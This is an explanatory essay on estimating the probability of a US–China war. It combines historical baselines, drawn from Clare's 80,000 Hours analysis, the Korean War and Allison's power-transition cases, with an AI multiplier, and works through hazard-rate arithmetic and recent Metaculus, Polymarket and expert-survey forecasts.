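# Estimating the risk of US–China war by multiplying a baseline by an AI factor

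## How a baseline and an AI multiplier are combined

Researchers and forecasters who estimate the chance of war between the United States and China draw much of their evidence from past wars, in which artificial intelligence (AI) played no part. One way to account for AI is to multiply. The forecaster chooses an event, such as a US–China war, and a period, such as ten years, and then estimates a baseline, which is the probability or yearly rate of war before any adjustment for AI. The forecaster then multiplies the baseline by a number M, the AI multiplier. An M of 2 doubles the risk, an M of 1 leaves it unchanged, and an M below 1 means that AI makes war less likely.

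*Great power conflict*, a study of war risk from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that a government that fears falling behind in AI may strike while it still can. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that automated warfare would leave less time to think in a crisis, and that states have gone to war before to stop power from shifting to a rival. They also describe ways AI could calm relations, such as by helping to monitor arms-control agreements, and they find the overall effect very hard to predict. It is therefore unclear whether the AI factor should raise or lower the baseline.

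### What counts as a war

The forecaster has to define war before estimating the baseline, because the definition alone can change the baseline by a factor of three. Among the datasets of past conflicts that Our World in Data describes, some require 1,000 deaths, others require 500 or a few dozen, and a few include conflicts in which nobody died.

A definition of war that requires only one death is too loose, because it could count a 2001 collision that nobody would call a war. A Chinese fighter jet hit an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea, and the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming*. Some betting markets set an even lower threshold. The rules of one Polymarket contract, which appear in Struct's *US x China Military clash before 2027?*, require only a use of force between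 the two militaries, such as a missile strike or an exchange of gunfire, with no minimum number of deaths.

A test based on formal declarations of war would miss some real wars and count declarations that involved no fighting. Congress has declared war 11 times, most recently in June 1942, according to the U.S. Senate's *About Declarations of War by Congress*. It never declared the Korean War, as Roos (2022) notes in *How Many Times Has the US Officially Declared War?*, although American and Chinese troops fought each other in it for more than two years. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *Codebook for War Declaration Militarized Interstate Incidents (MIIs)*, reviewed declarations since 1816 and concluded that most were one-day political statements. The typical case in the older data was a state declaring war on an Axis power so that it could attend the conference that became the United Nations.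 The test would also count Iran's declaration of war on Japan in March 1945.

Most researchers define war by a death toll. The Correlates of War project, an academic effort to catalogue every war since 1816, defines it as sustained combat between organised armed forces with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. It counts only military deaths, as Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War*. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) also uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths, but it counts them by calendar year and includes civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment. It classes a conflict with 25 to 999 deaths in a year as minor. The two rules would give much the same answer for a battle at sea but could give different answers if missiles hit cities.

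Taiwan is the most obvious place for a US–China war to start, and its own forces would be fighting too. The usual Correlates of War total includes the losses of every state in the war, so if Taiwan's dead are included, the conflict could pass 1,000 deaths when American and Chinese units had barely fought each other. A separate dataset in Correlates of War's *COW War Data, 1816* avoids this problem by covering pairs of states. Each state in a pair must lose at least 100 people in battles with the other, or send at least 1,000 troops into those battles.

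Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, show how much the death threshold matters. *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) uses the 1,000-death threshold, according to 80,000 Hours. In November 2025 its pooled forecast was 15%, the same as for a related question about war before 2050. A third question, *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic of China...*, uses a threshold of 100 deaths by 2050, and in January 2025 the forecast from its 79 forecasters was 44.5%. The comparison is rough because the forecasters differ and the forecasts are ten months apart. But if the 2050 war question also uses 1,000 deaths, lowering the threshold to 100 roughly triples the estimate for reasons unrelated to AI.

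M also depends on the death threshold. If AI mainly reduces the time leaders have to stop a clash from growing, it will raise the chance of at least 1,000 deaths by a larger factor than the chance of at least 100. The baseline and the multiplier should therefore use the same threshold. The most useful event to estimate is direct fighting between American and Chinese forces that kills at least 1,000 troops within a year, because it matches both the historical data and a forecasting question that many people have answered.

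### Probability, odds and hazard

"Ten times the risk" is ambiguous, because risk can mean a probability, the odds or a hazard.

A probability runs from 0 to 1. People usually want a cumulative probability, the chance of at least one war within a stated period. Odds are the chance that war comes divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability P corresponds to odds of P / (1 − P), and a 20% chance is odds of 0.25, or one to four. A hazard is the rate at which war breaks out per year, given that it has not yet broken out. Unlike a probability, a hazard has no upper limit. A constant hazard of 2 per year would mean that peace lasts six months on average.

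If the hazard stays constant, it converts to a cumulative probability as follows:

P = 1 − exp(−hazard × years)

The chance of war is 1 minus the chance that peace lasts. If a year is divided into n short slices, each with a chance of hazard/n that war starts, peace lasts the year with probability (1 − hazard/n)^n, which approaches exp(−hazard) as the slices get shorter. Peace lasts several years with probability exp(−hazard × years).

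80,000 Hours does a similar calculation. It assumes a 2% chance each year of great-power war (direct fighting between two of the most powerful states, not only the United States and China) and computes 1 − 0.98^77, or about 80%, for the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. Treating the 2% as a hazard rate gives 79%. The yearly risks have to be compounded because adding 2% for each of the 77 years would give 154%.

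Solving the formula for the hazard gives −ln(1 − P) / years. In a later estimate, 80,000 Hours lowers the historical rate and gets a probability of 45% over the same 77 years. That implies a constant hazard of about 0.78% a year, or about 19% over the 27 years to 2050. 80,000 Hours gives 22%, which is a little high if the risk is constant.

The annual hazard probably isn't constant, as 80,000 Hours itself warns. The calculation can account for this by replacing hazard × years with the sum of each year's hazard.

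### Ten years at one per cent

Suppose the baseline hazard is 1% a year, a round number chosen for illustration. Over ten years, hazard × years is 0.1, and the cumulative probability is 1 − exp(−0.1), or 9.5%. If AI competition makes war "ten times as likely", then M = 10.

The same baseline and multiplier give different probabilities of war depending on what M scales. If M scales the probability, the result is ten times 9.5%, or 95%. If M scales the hazard, the hazard rises from 1% to 10% a year, and the probability over ten years is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. If M scales the odds, they rise from about 0.105 to about 1.05, which converts to a probability of 51%.

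| M | Scaling the ten-year probability | Scaling the hazard | Scaling the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% | 17% |
| 5 | 48% | 39% | 34% |
| 10 | 95% | 63% | 51% |
| 11 | 105% | 67% | 54% |

Multiplying a baseline probability of 9.5% directly by M = 11 gives about 105%, which is impossible. Multiplying the hazard or the odds instead keeps the probability below 100%, however large M gets. At M = 2 the choice of method hardly matters. Scaling the hazard turns a baseline probability P into 1 − (1 − P)^M, which for M = 2 is 2P − P². This is lower than plain doubling by P², which is less than one percentage point when P is 9.5%. More generally, the three methods give answers within about three percentage points of one another as long as M × P stays below about 20%. The answers can differ much more when a large multiplier is applied to a long period.

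Much of the disagreement between the methods comes from applying the multiplier to the whole decade at once. If the forecaster instead applied M = 10 to each year and compounded the ten years, scaling the probability would give 65%, scaling the hazard 63% and scaling the odds 62%. Scaling the hazard is the best default because it is the only method that gives the same result whether the multiplier is applied by the year or by the decade. It can also handle an AI effect that starts late. If the hazard stays at 1% a year for seven years and M = 10 applies only to the last three, the yearly hazards add up to 0.37 and the ten-year probability is 31%, half of what it would be if the multiplier applied from the start.

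There is also a case for applying the multiplier to the odds of war. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. 80,000 Hours describes its approach this way, with the historical base rate as a prior, which it revises to account for the modern world. A forecaster who treats AI competition as evidence about how dangerous the coming years are should therefore multiply the odds, while one who thinks AI makes crises start more often, or end in war more often, is describing a change in the hazard.

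M is a ratio between a world with the AI competition and one without it, whichever quantity it scales. *US-China war before 2035?*, a small Metaculus experiment by the user will_aldred, compared two worlds in this way on another subject. The forecast probability of war was 10% if a condition about American sea-launched cruise missiles came true and 4% if it did not. The implied multiplier is 2.5 on the probability, about 2.6 on the hazard and about 2.7 on the odds. Only six people took part and the platform annulled the "no" branch, so the forecasts provide almost no evidence about missiles. The two forecasts could also differ without the missiles causing war, since a tense relationship could produce both the missiles and the war, and the same problem would arise with AI.

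### Why people multiply

The method is useful because it separates a question with some data from a question with almost none. Wars between powerful states are rare, but there are centuries of them to count, whereas nobody has observed two nuclear-armed powers competing over AI that can do most human work. Keeping the questions separate means that new historical data can change the baseline without changing M, and that two people who disagree about the final figure can tell whether they disagree about history or about AI.

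A multiplier can also describe the effect of older technologies. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours says it is plausible that nuclear deterrence makes great-power war about ten times less likely, though it acknowledges real uncertainty. In the notation used for AI, that is an M of 0.1. The nuclear figure is still a guess despite eighty years of experience, and there is far less evidence for the AI figure.

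Multiplying the baseline by M also compounds the uncertainty in each. If a forecaster puts the baseline hazard between 0.5% and 2% a year and M between 1 and 10, the ten-year probability of war could be anywhere from 5% to 86%. Replacing an uncertain M with its average overstates the probability, because each further increase in the hazard adds less to the probability than the one before. If M is equally likely to be 1 or 10, the chance of war in the example is the average of 9.5% and 63%, or about 36%, but using the average M of 5.5 gives 42%.

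The reliability of a published figure of this kind depends on what supports the baseline and M, and on whether the baseline already includes some of the AI risk that M then adds again. Using a single M also assumes that AI makes all the existing routes to war more or less dangerous in the same proportion. That may be a fair description of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders have less time to decide. It does not fit a strike on a rival's data centres to stop an AI project, because that route has a hazard of zero without AI, and multiplying by M leaves it at zero. The forecaster has to estimate a separate hazard for such a route and add it to the baseline.

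## Baselines from the record of past wars

Stephen Clare's 80,000 Hours study bases its 45% estimate on a count of past wars. The estimate covers every pair of great powers, so it must be narrowed to the United States and China before it can serve as a baseline.

### Clare's estimate

Great powers have fought about two major wars a century over the past 500 years, from which Clare estimates a risk of 2% a year. He takes the count from *Only the Dead*, a 2019 book by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller. According to a note in the 80,000 Hours study, the count covers only "general wars". Jack Levy, another political scientist, compiled one of the underlying lists. He counted a war as general only if it involved at least two-thirds of the great powers and caused more than 1,000 battle deaths per million people. He found ten in five centuries, but the seven lists he later compared average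 only 1.5 a century.

The Crimean War of the 1850s fails Levy's test because only three of the five great powers fought in it. A war between the United States and China would fail it too if the other great powers stayed out. The 2% therefore applies to a larger and rarer event than a US–China war with 1,000 deaths. Counting all wars between great powers would give a higher rate.

At 2% a year, the chance of no general war in the 77 years from 1945 to 2022 is 0.98^77, or 21%. At 1.5 wars a century it is 31%. The peace since 1945 could therefore be luck. Clare calls this the "constant risk" hypothesis and credits Braumoeller with the best case for it. The alternative, "durable peace", is that nuclear deterrence, trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy have made war less likely. (Democracy cannot explain peace between the United States and China, since China is not one.)

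Clare gives some weight to each hypothesis, then updates those weights based on the 77 years of peace. He assumes the yearly risk is 80% lower, or 0.4%, under the durable peace hypothesis.

| | Constant risk | Durable peace |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of war | 2% | 0.4% |
| Weight before considering the peace since 1945 | 65% | 35% |
| Chance of 77 years without war | 21% | 73% |
| Weight after considering it | 35% | 65% |
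| Chance of war in the next 77 years | 79% | 27% |

The new weights come from Bayes' rule. Multiplying each starting weight by the chance of 77 peaceful years gives about 0.14 for constant risk and 0.26 for durable peace. Dividing each product by their sum gives new weights of 35% and 65%. Averaging the two forecasts in the last row with these weights gives 45%.

Clare found that raising the starting weight on constant risk from 65% to 80% moves the answer from 45% to 55%, and lowering it to 40% moves the answer to 35%. The assumption that durable peace cuts the yearly risk by 80% matters about as much. If the cut were 90%, the answer would be 35%.

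The mixture of two hypotheses also explains the 22% that 80,000 Hours gives for the years to 2050, where a constant hazard would give 19%. Running both hypotheses forward for 27 years and averaging them gives 21%, and 28 years gives 22%. The study describes the figure as what follows if the probability is constant over time, but a mixture does not behave that way. Its hazard starts at about 0.96% a year and falls to about 0.81% by 2050 if peace lasts, because each peaceful year shifts more weight to durable peace. Over the next ten years the mixture gives a 9% chance of war, against 7.5% for a constant 0.78%. The difference is small, but it falls in the years when most forecasters would want to apply an AI multiplier. (Clare's overall judgement of about one in three by 2050 draws on other evidence too.)

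### Whether war has declined

How much weight to give the assumption of constant risk depends on whether war is dying out, which has long been disputed. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that it is. 80,000 Hours writes, in the introduction to an interview with Braumoeller, that Pinker and other optimists think modern reasoning and moral attitudes are gradually making states less inclined to start wars. Braumoeller wrote *Only the Dead* partly as a reply to Pinker. He says in the interview that he wanted Pinker to be right, but that he found a decline in only one of the three senses of "decline of war" he examined, and only at the end of the Cold War.

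Wars are too rare to reveal much about trends, so Braumoeller relies mainly on smaller clashes between states, using Correlates of War project records that go back to 1816. He first counted every use of force. Pinker objected that some of these, such as an American warship firing missiles at a country that cannot respond, had no realistic chance of becoming a war. Braumoeller accepted the point and switched to clashes in which both sides used force. He divides the number of these clashes by the number of pairs of states that could plausibly have fought, which depends on how strong the states were and how far apart.

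To look for changes in this rate, Braumoeller used a program that tries different years as turning points and compares the rates before and after each. The program also shuffles the data thousands of times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. The rate of clashes rose gradually over the two centuries, then fell by more than half when the Cold War ended. Some versions of the test also show a rise in the 1860s or a fall around the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis, but none shows the long decline we would expect if Pinker were right.

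The data start in a peaceful period, just after the Napoleonic Wars, and include only twenty-odd states in 1816, nearly all of them European. Braumoeller accepts that the early rules for what counts as a state are too centred on Europe, though he thinks his tests can cope with a peaceful starting point. Over a longer period, according to *The Past and Future of War*, great powers were at war 95% of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 71% in the eighteenth and 29% between 1815 and 1914. These percentages would fall if wars became shorter, even if new wars broke out just as often, but they still make it harder to treat five centuries as one process with a fixed rate.

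In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) tested the idea of constant risk by asking whether the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 could have come from a process that never changed. He counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers, which put it in the deadliest quarter. Large wars began once every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

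Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. He kept the real starting dates but drew the size of each war at random from the historical list, so the simulated risk did not change in 1945. The chance of a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940 was 62%. Even a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939, with ten large wars in 27 years or fewer, had an 11% chance. He first published these results in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018).

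Large wars became half as frequent after 1940, but the test did not show that the change was more than chance. Clauset estimates that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to become statistically significant. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gives a range of 100 to 140 years and says a model that included who fought and why might need somewhat less. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, Braumoeller says another 70 to 75 years without a war on the scale of the world wars would be enough. His figure follows from the 2% rate, since the chance of having no such war drops below 5% after about 148 years.

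These tests therefore do not rule out a much lower baseline. Half the historical rate would fit Clauset's data well. A book note from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, criticizes Braumoeller's work on the size of wars on similar grounds. It accepts that states have not steadily become less likely to start conflicts, but objects that he treated wars before and after World War II as identical after failing to find a difference between them. It adds that several recent papers do find a break around 1950. A review of his book *Only the Dead* from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, is more favorable to the main result, that wars have become neither more nor less frequent since 1816, but notes exceptions such as Western Europe after 1945.

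Some of the disagreement comes from what the two sides measure. Pinker looks at the share of the world's population that dies in war, which is the right measure of how dangerous war is for an average person. Clauset points out that world population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. Dividing by world population also assumes that if Canada's population doubled, a war in Yemen would become more violent. Braumoeller's measure is more useful for a forecaster who needs the chance that a war starts between two particular states. That chance could be unchanged even if Pinker is right about the average person.

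Neither measure isolates the great powers. Clauset's data cover wars worldwide, and he notes that more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset the peace among European powers. The worldwide rate could therefore have stayed constant even if the risk of war between nuclear-armed states fell steeply. Clare's mixture is a reasonable response to such thin evidence, but its weights are judgements. Given this dispute, one could defend a rate for general wars anywhere from 0.4% to 2% a year.

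### From all great powers to one pair

Clare's 45% corresponds to an average hazard of about 0.78% a year for all great powers together. To get a rate for the United States and China, the forecaster multiplies this hazard by a share, the chance that the two fight each other if a great-power war breaks out.

Clare counts four great powers (the United States, China, Russia and India), which makes six pairs. If every war involved one pair and all pairs were equally likely to fight, the US–China share would be one-sixth and the hazard about 0.13% a year. But Clauset stresses that pairs of states differ widely in how likely they are to fight. One war can also involve several pairs, so the shares of the six pairs can add up to more than 100%. For example, if ten allies fight ten others, the Correlates of War project records one war in its main list but up to 100 uses of force between pairs in its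 data on disputes.

Geography lowers the US–China share. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), a study of wars in Europe, finds that states with a common border were much more likely to fight than states without one. 80,000 Hours cites a count in which 88% of wars between 1816 and 1980 began between neighbours. China borders India and Russia, but the Pacific separates it from the United States.

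The politics of the relationship raise the share. The United States and China spend the most on their militaries, and they disagree over Taiwan. 80,000 Hours also thinks China's faster growth creates a commitment problem, in which a bargain that suits both sides today may not suit the stronger side later. It considers a US–China war the most worrying possibility.

If the US–China pair accounts for half of the total risk, the baseline is about 0.4% a year, three times the equal-share figure. One-half is a judgement and may be slightly too high. 80,000 Hours quotes Metaculus forecasts for US–China, US–Russia and China–India wars. If each hazard is constant, these forecasts imply that the US–China pair accounts for just under 40% of the combined hazard. The forecasters may also have considered AI, which a baseline should exclude.

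### Counting the Korean War

A forecaster can avoid choosing a share by counting wars between the United States and China directly. The People's Republic of China was founded in October 1949, so the record now covers 77 dyad-years (one dyad-year is one pair of states observed for one year). It contains one war if the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 counts as a US–China war, and none otherwise.

Clare's calculation treats the whole period since 1945 as peaceful, although he describes the Korean War as the last war in which soldiers of rival great powers fought each other. This is consistent with his 2% rate, because the last of Levy's general wars is World War II, but Levy's longer list of wars between great powers includes Korea. The Correlates of War project also counts Korea as a war between states, and the US–China pair easily meets its test for pairs of states.

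The Korean War clearly counts toward a US–China baseline with a threshold of 1,000 military deaths. It also resembles the war people now fear most, since both armies were fighting over a third territory. If Clare's calculation included it, the evidence would be one war in 77 years, which is more likely under constant risk than under durable peace. The weight on constant risk would rise to 73%, and the chance of a great-power war by 2100 would rise from 45% to about 65%. The 65% figure is rough because it adds a smaller war to a rate meant for general wars.

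Dividing wars by years would give a hazard of zero if Korea does not count, which is absurd. Statisticians avoid this by starting with a prior, a range of rates that seem possible before anyone looks at the data. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for people who want the prior to carry little information. It follows a rule that gives equivalent answers however the forecaster expresses the rate, for instance as wars per year or as years per war. When events occur at a constant rate, its effect is to add half an event to the count:

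estimated hazard = (wars + 0.5) / years

With no wars in 77 years, the estimate is 0.5/77, or about 0.65% a year. Counting one conflict as a war triples the estimate to 1.5/77, or about 1.95% a year.

Both estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval is almost zero to 2.5% a year with no wars, and 0.2% to 5.1% with one war. With no wars, the estimate also depends heavily on the prior, because the half a war that the prior adds is the whole numerator. A prior that treated all rates as equally likely would add a full war and double the estimate to 1.3%.

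One reason to leave Korea out is that China had no nuclear weapons until 1964. But starting the count in 1964 gives 62 peaceful years and a hazard of 0.5/62, or 0.81%. This is higher than the 0.65% from 77 peaceful years, because a shorter peace is weaker evidence of safety. A forecaster who thinks nuclear weapons prevent war therefore has to lower the rate separately, as Clare does with his durable-peace hypothesis. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* notes that peace among major powers has coincided with nuclear weapons, which supports some reduction but does not establish how large it should be.

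A forecaster who is unsure whether to count the Korean War can average the estimates with and without it, which gives 1.3% a year. Excluding the war completely is hard to justify if the forecast is about direct fighting between American and Chinese forces, since the war included such fighting.

### Allison's rising powers

The political scientist Graham Allison uses a narrower reference class (the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate). In *Destined for War*, he counts 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which (75%) ended in war.

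The main objection is to how Allison chose his cases. Deciding which states were rising and which were ruling takes judgment, and peaceful transitions are easier to overlook than rivalries that ended in war. If Allison had missed eight peaceful transitions, for example, the rate of war would fall from 12 in 16 (75%) to 12 in 24 (50%). 80,000 Hours notes that most other analyses find a smaller effect than Allison's, and that the result depends on the data and the definition of a power transition.

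Allison has replied that his list is meant to contain every case since about 1500, so critics should not judge it as a sample. He also stresses that war is not inevitable, since four of the rivalries ended without one. Completeness answers the charge that he picked an unrepresentative sample, but which cases belong on the list still depends on his definition of a case. Even if every case is sound, 16 are too few to estimate the underlying rate of war precisely, and applying the Jeffreys prior to them gives a range of about 50% to 90%.

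Both of Allison's cases after 1945, the Cold War and Germany's rise within Europe since 1990, stayed peaceful. Two cases are far too few to show that the pattern has ended. But the Cold War is the only case on his list in which both rivals had large nuclear arsenals, as the United States and China do now.

Allison's 75% is the chance of war per power transition, with no fixed period. To compare it with the other baselines, the forecaster has to assume how long a transition lasts. A 75% chance corresponds to a hazard of about 2.8% a year over 50 years, or about 4.6% a year over 30 years.

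| Basis for the US–China baseline | Yearly hazard | Chance of war in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One-sixth of Clare's rate for all great powers | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Half of Clare's rate | 0.4% | 4% |
| Direct count, Korea excluded | 0.65% | 6% |
| Direct count, Korea included | 1.95% | 18% |
| Allison's 75%, spread over 50 years | 2.8% | 24% |

The highest hazard in the table is about twenty times the lowest. The choice of past cases can therefore change the estimate more than an AI multiplier of 10 would.

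Allison's 75% baseline is also so high that a multiplier can't raise it much. No probability can exceed 100%, so an M applied directly to the 75% can be at most 1.33 (1/0.75). Applying M to the hazard instead keeps the probability below 100%, but the increase is still limited. Doubling the hazard over the whole transition raises the chance of war from 75% to 94%, a relative increase of only 25%.

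Using Allison's rate as the baseline for an AI multiplier also leads to double counting. Every case on his list involves a shift in power between two rivals, and the most common argument that AI makes war more likely is that it could cause such a shift. A forecaster who starts from 75% and then multiplies for that reason counts the power shift twice. To avoid this, M would cover only what AI adds to an ordinary power transition, such as a much faster shift or less time for leaders to think in a crisis.

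Clare's baseline has a milder version of the same problem. Some great-power wars of the past five centuries began with a shift in power, so the 2% already includes part of the danger from such shifts. But the rate is an average over quiet and dangerous decades, which leaves more for a multiplier to add. An M of 3 might be defensible on a baseline of 0.4% a year and excessive on one of 2.8%, even if the forecasters using them agree about what AI will do.

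## Baselines from forecasters and expert surveys

Forecasters can estimate the chance of a US–China war without choosing a set of past wars to count. They can consider Taiwan, nuclear weapons and trade as they stand now. They can also consider AI, so multiplying their estimates by an AI factor may count some of the risk twice.

### The chance of a US–China war

In 2021, MetaculusOutlooks and TomL opened a Metaculus question about war before 2035. By November 2025, 575 people had answered it, and their pooled forecast was 15%, which implies a hazard of about 1.8% a year over the nine years left.

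The forecast has changed a lot over time. 80,000 Hours recorded 17% in June 2023, or about 1.6% a year. By December 2024 the forecast was 9%, or 0.9% a year. The question, from MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, then had 433 forecasters, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 5% to 20%. Taking the baseline in November 2025 instead of eleven months earlier would have nearly doubled it, which has about the same effect as an M of 2.

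Forecasts for other periods are hard to reconcile. Sixty people put the chance of a war before 2050 at 15%, the same as the forecast for 2035. Taken literally, the two forecasts imply no risk between 2035 and 2050. The 2035 forecast deserves more weight because nearly ten times as many people contributed to it.

Prediction markets cover shorter periods. In May 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 7% chance of a military clash of any size before 2027, according to Struct. The table spreads each forecast's probability evenly over the time between the forecast date and its deadline.

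| Event | Forecast | Participation and date | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| War before 2035, 1,000 deaths | 15% | 575 forecasters, November 2025 | 1.8% |
| War before 2050 | 15% | 60 forecasters, November 2025 | 0.7% |
| "Active warfare" before 2027 | 2.5% | 294 forecasters, November 2025 | 2.3% |
| Conflict with 100 deaths before 2050 | 49% | 87 forecasters, 2025 | 2.8% |
| Clash of any size before 2027 | 7% | $112,000 traded, May 2026 | 12% |

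Forecasts over very short periods convert badly into yearly rates. Manifold's *Will the US and China be at war by July 4th?*, a play-money market with 27 traders, stood at 1.7% in May 2026. That price implies a risk of roughly 10% a year, even though the market's rule excluded minor skirmishes. At the Metaculus rate of 1.8% a year, the price should have been about 0.25%, but traders gain almost nothing by correcting such a small error.

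### How much the death threshold matters

Metaculus forecasters gave a 49% chance of a US–China conflict that kills at least 100 people before 2050, and a 15% chance of war by the same date. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *War between the US and China* noted a similar gap between two earlier figures, 53% for 100 deaths by 2050 and 16% for war by 2035. The commenter thought 100 deaths fell well short of a war and put the chance of a serious war by 2050 at 10–20%.

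Any war that kills 1,000 troops also kills 100 people, so the two forecasts for 2050 imply that a conflict with 100 deaths has about a 31% chance (15/49) of growing into a war. But the 15% forecast for war by 2050 is probably too low. If the 1.8% annual hazard from the 2035 question lasted until 2050, the chance of war by then would be 35%, and a conflict with 100 deaths would have a 71% chance (35/49) of growing into a war.

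The difference changes the upper limit on M. If AI caused no additional clashes and only made existing ones more likely to become wars, M could be at most 3.3 if 31% of deadly clashes already become wars, and at most 1.4 if 71% do. M could be larger only if AI also caused more clashes.

### Taiwan

Most of the forecast risk seems to come from a possible conflict over Taiwan. Metaculus forecasters gave a 70% chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan will kill at least 100 people before 2050, and a 75% chance that allied nations would give Taiwan direct military support if it does. Multiplying the two gives 53%, close to the 49% forecast for a deadly US–China conflict, although the support could come from another ally or stop short of fighting.

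Forecasts of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan are more common than forecasts of a US–China war. The Metaculus question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) had 886 forecasters by November 2025.

| Taiwan event | Forecast | Participation and date | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion before 2028 (Metaculus) | 10% | 886 forecasters, November 2025 | 5% |
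| Invasion before 2028 (Polymarket) | 13% | $2.3 million traded, July 2026 | 10% |
| Invasion before 2030 (Manifold) | 32% | 938 traders, play money, May 2026 | 11% |
| Full blockade before 2030 (Metaculus) | 40% | 90 forecasters, November 2025 | 12% |

The gap between Metaculus and Polymarket comes partly from their different rules. Metaculus requires China to deploy at least 1,000 troops to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule, according to a comment on Manifold. The Polymarket rule, which Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* reproduces, covers an offensive to take any inhabited territory that Taiwan governs. An attack on Kinmen, a small island just off the Chinese coast, would count on Polymarket but not on Metaculus. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* follows the Metaculus rule, so a looser definition cannot explain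 its high price.

Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces...* (2025) set a threshold far below war. Two deaths in total among Chinese and Taiwanese forces before October 2026 would have been enough. Those forces included militia and law enforcement, so a collision between coast guard ships could have met the threshold. Even an accurate forecast on that question would not provide a baseline for a US–China war.

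Market prices for unlikely events can also stay too high, because betting against them ties up money for a small return. At a price of 13%, a "no" share costs 87 cents and pays a dollar at the end of 2027 if China has not invaded. Someone who thought the true chance was 7% could expect to earn about 7% over 17 months by buying it, or less than 5% a year before any interest. The people closest to the dispute are also largely absent from the market, because China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Macau do not permit such betting, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026).

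The price of a prediction market contract can fall simply because less time remains before its deadline. *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reported a Polymarket price of 13% in January for an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2026. By early May the price was 7%, but much of that drop came from the shorter time remaining, since the implied hazard fell only from about 14% to 11% a year. The contract for the end of 2027 was at 15.5% in mid-June, according to *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (TradingPedia, 2026), and at 13% in late July.

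A forecast of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan cannot serve as a baseline for US–China war. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 41% chance of an invasion before 2035, while the forecast for a US–China war four months later was 15%. This gap suggests that forecasters expect most invasions either not to involve American forces or to cause fewer than 1,000 deaths. The invasion forecasts are also unstable, with the figure for 2028 falling from 20% in July 2025 to 10% in November.

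### Expert surveys

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveys geopolitical experts each year about the coming decade. In its fall 2025 survey, 40% expected another world war by 2036, according to the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* (2026). Semafor's *China set to supplant US in next decade, analysts predict* (2026) reports that around 450 people from 72 countries took part. The result most relevant to a US–China war, reported in TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036*, is that 70% believed China would try to take Taiwan by force within the next decade. That share was 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that.

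These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035*, the 65% combines people who "somewhat" agreed with people who "strongly" agreed, while 24% disagreed. If people agree with a prediction when they think it more likely than not, a 70% share is consistent with an average probability anywhere from 35% to 85%. The average is near 35% if everyone who agrees thinks the chance is barely above one-half and everyone else thinks it is zero. It is near 85% if those who agree are certain and the rest think the chance is close to one-half.

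The same arithmetic gives an average probability of world war anywhere from 20% to 70%. A world war is also a much larger event than a US–China war. According to Semafor's *Fears of global war grow among security experts*, the previous year's question described a multifront conflict among great powers, so a war between the United States and China alone might not count. The survey is better evidence of experts' growing worry about Taiwan than of any particular rate.

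Two other expert assessments rank dangers without attaching probabilities, so neither can be converted into a hazard rate. Tsinghua CISS, a center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, surveyed and interviewed dozens of senior experts and ranked the Taiwan Strait first among ten security risks facing China in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, listed a crisis between China and Taiwan alongside a worsening war in Ukraine and American strikes inside Venezuela, according to Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*. 80,000 Hours found surprisingly few expert predictions of major war, and it warns against relying on the one survey it cites, from the Project for the Study of the 21st Century.

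The Tsinghua scholar Yan Xuetong forecasts a lower risk of direct US–China war through 2035, even though he expects the contest over AI to grow, according to *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (2026).

### How accurate such forecasts are

The Metaculus crowd forecast on whether China would invade Taiwan before 2025 scored 90.6, on a scale where 100 means complete confidence in the right answer and 0 means a forecast of 50%. A steady forecast of 94% "no" would have earned about the same score. A steady 99% "no" would have scored higher, so the crowd's high score mostly reflects an easy question.

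On a related question, forecasters either started too high or were unlucky. In October 2024, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will armed conflicts between the Republic of China (Taiwan) and the People's...* was a 10% chance of 100 deaths between China and Taiwan before 2026. By August 2025 it was 1%, and the year ended without such a conflict. The shorter time left explains only part of the drop, since the implied hazard fell from about 9% a year to under 3%.

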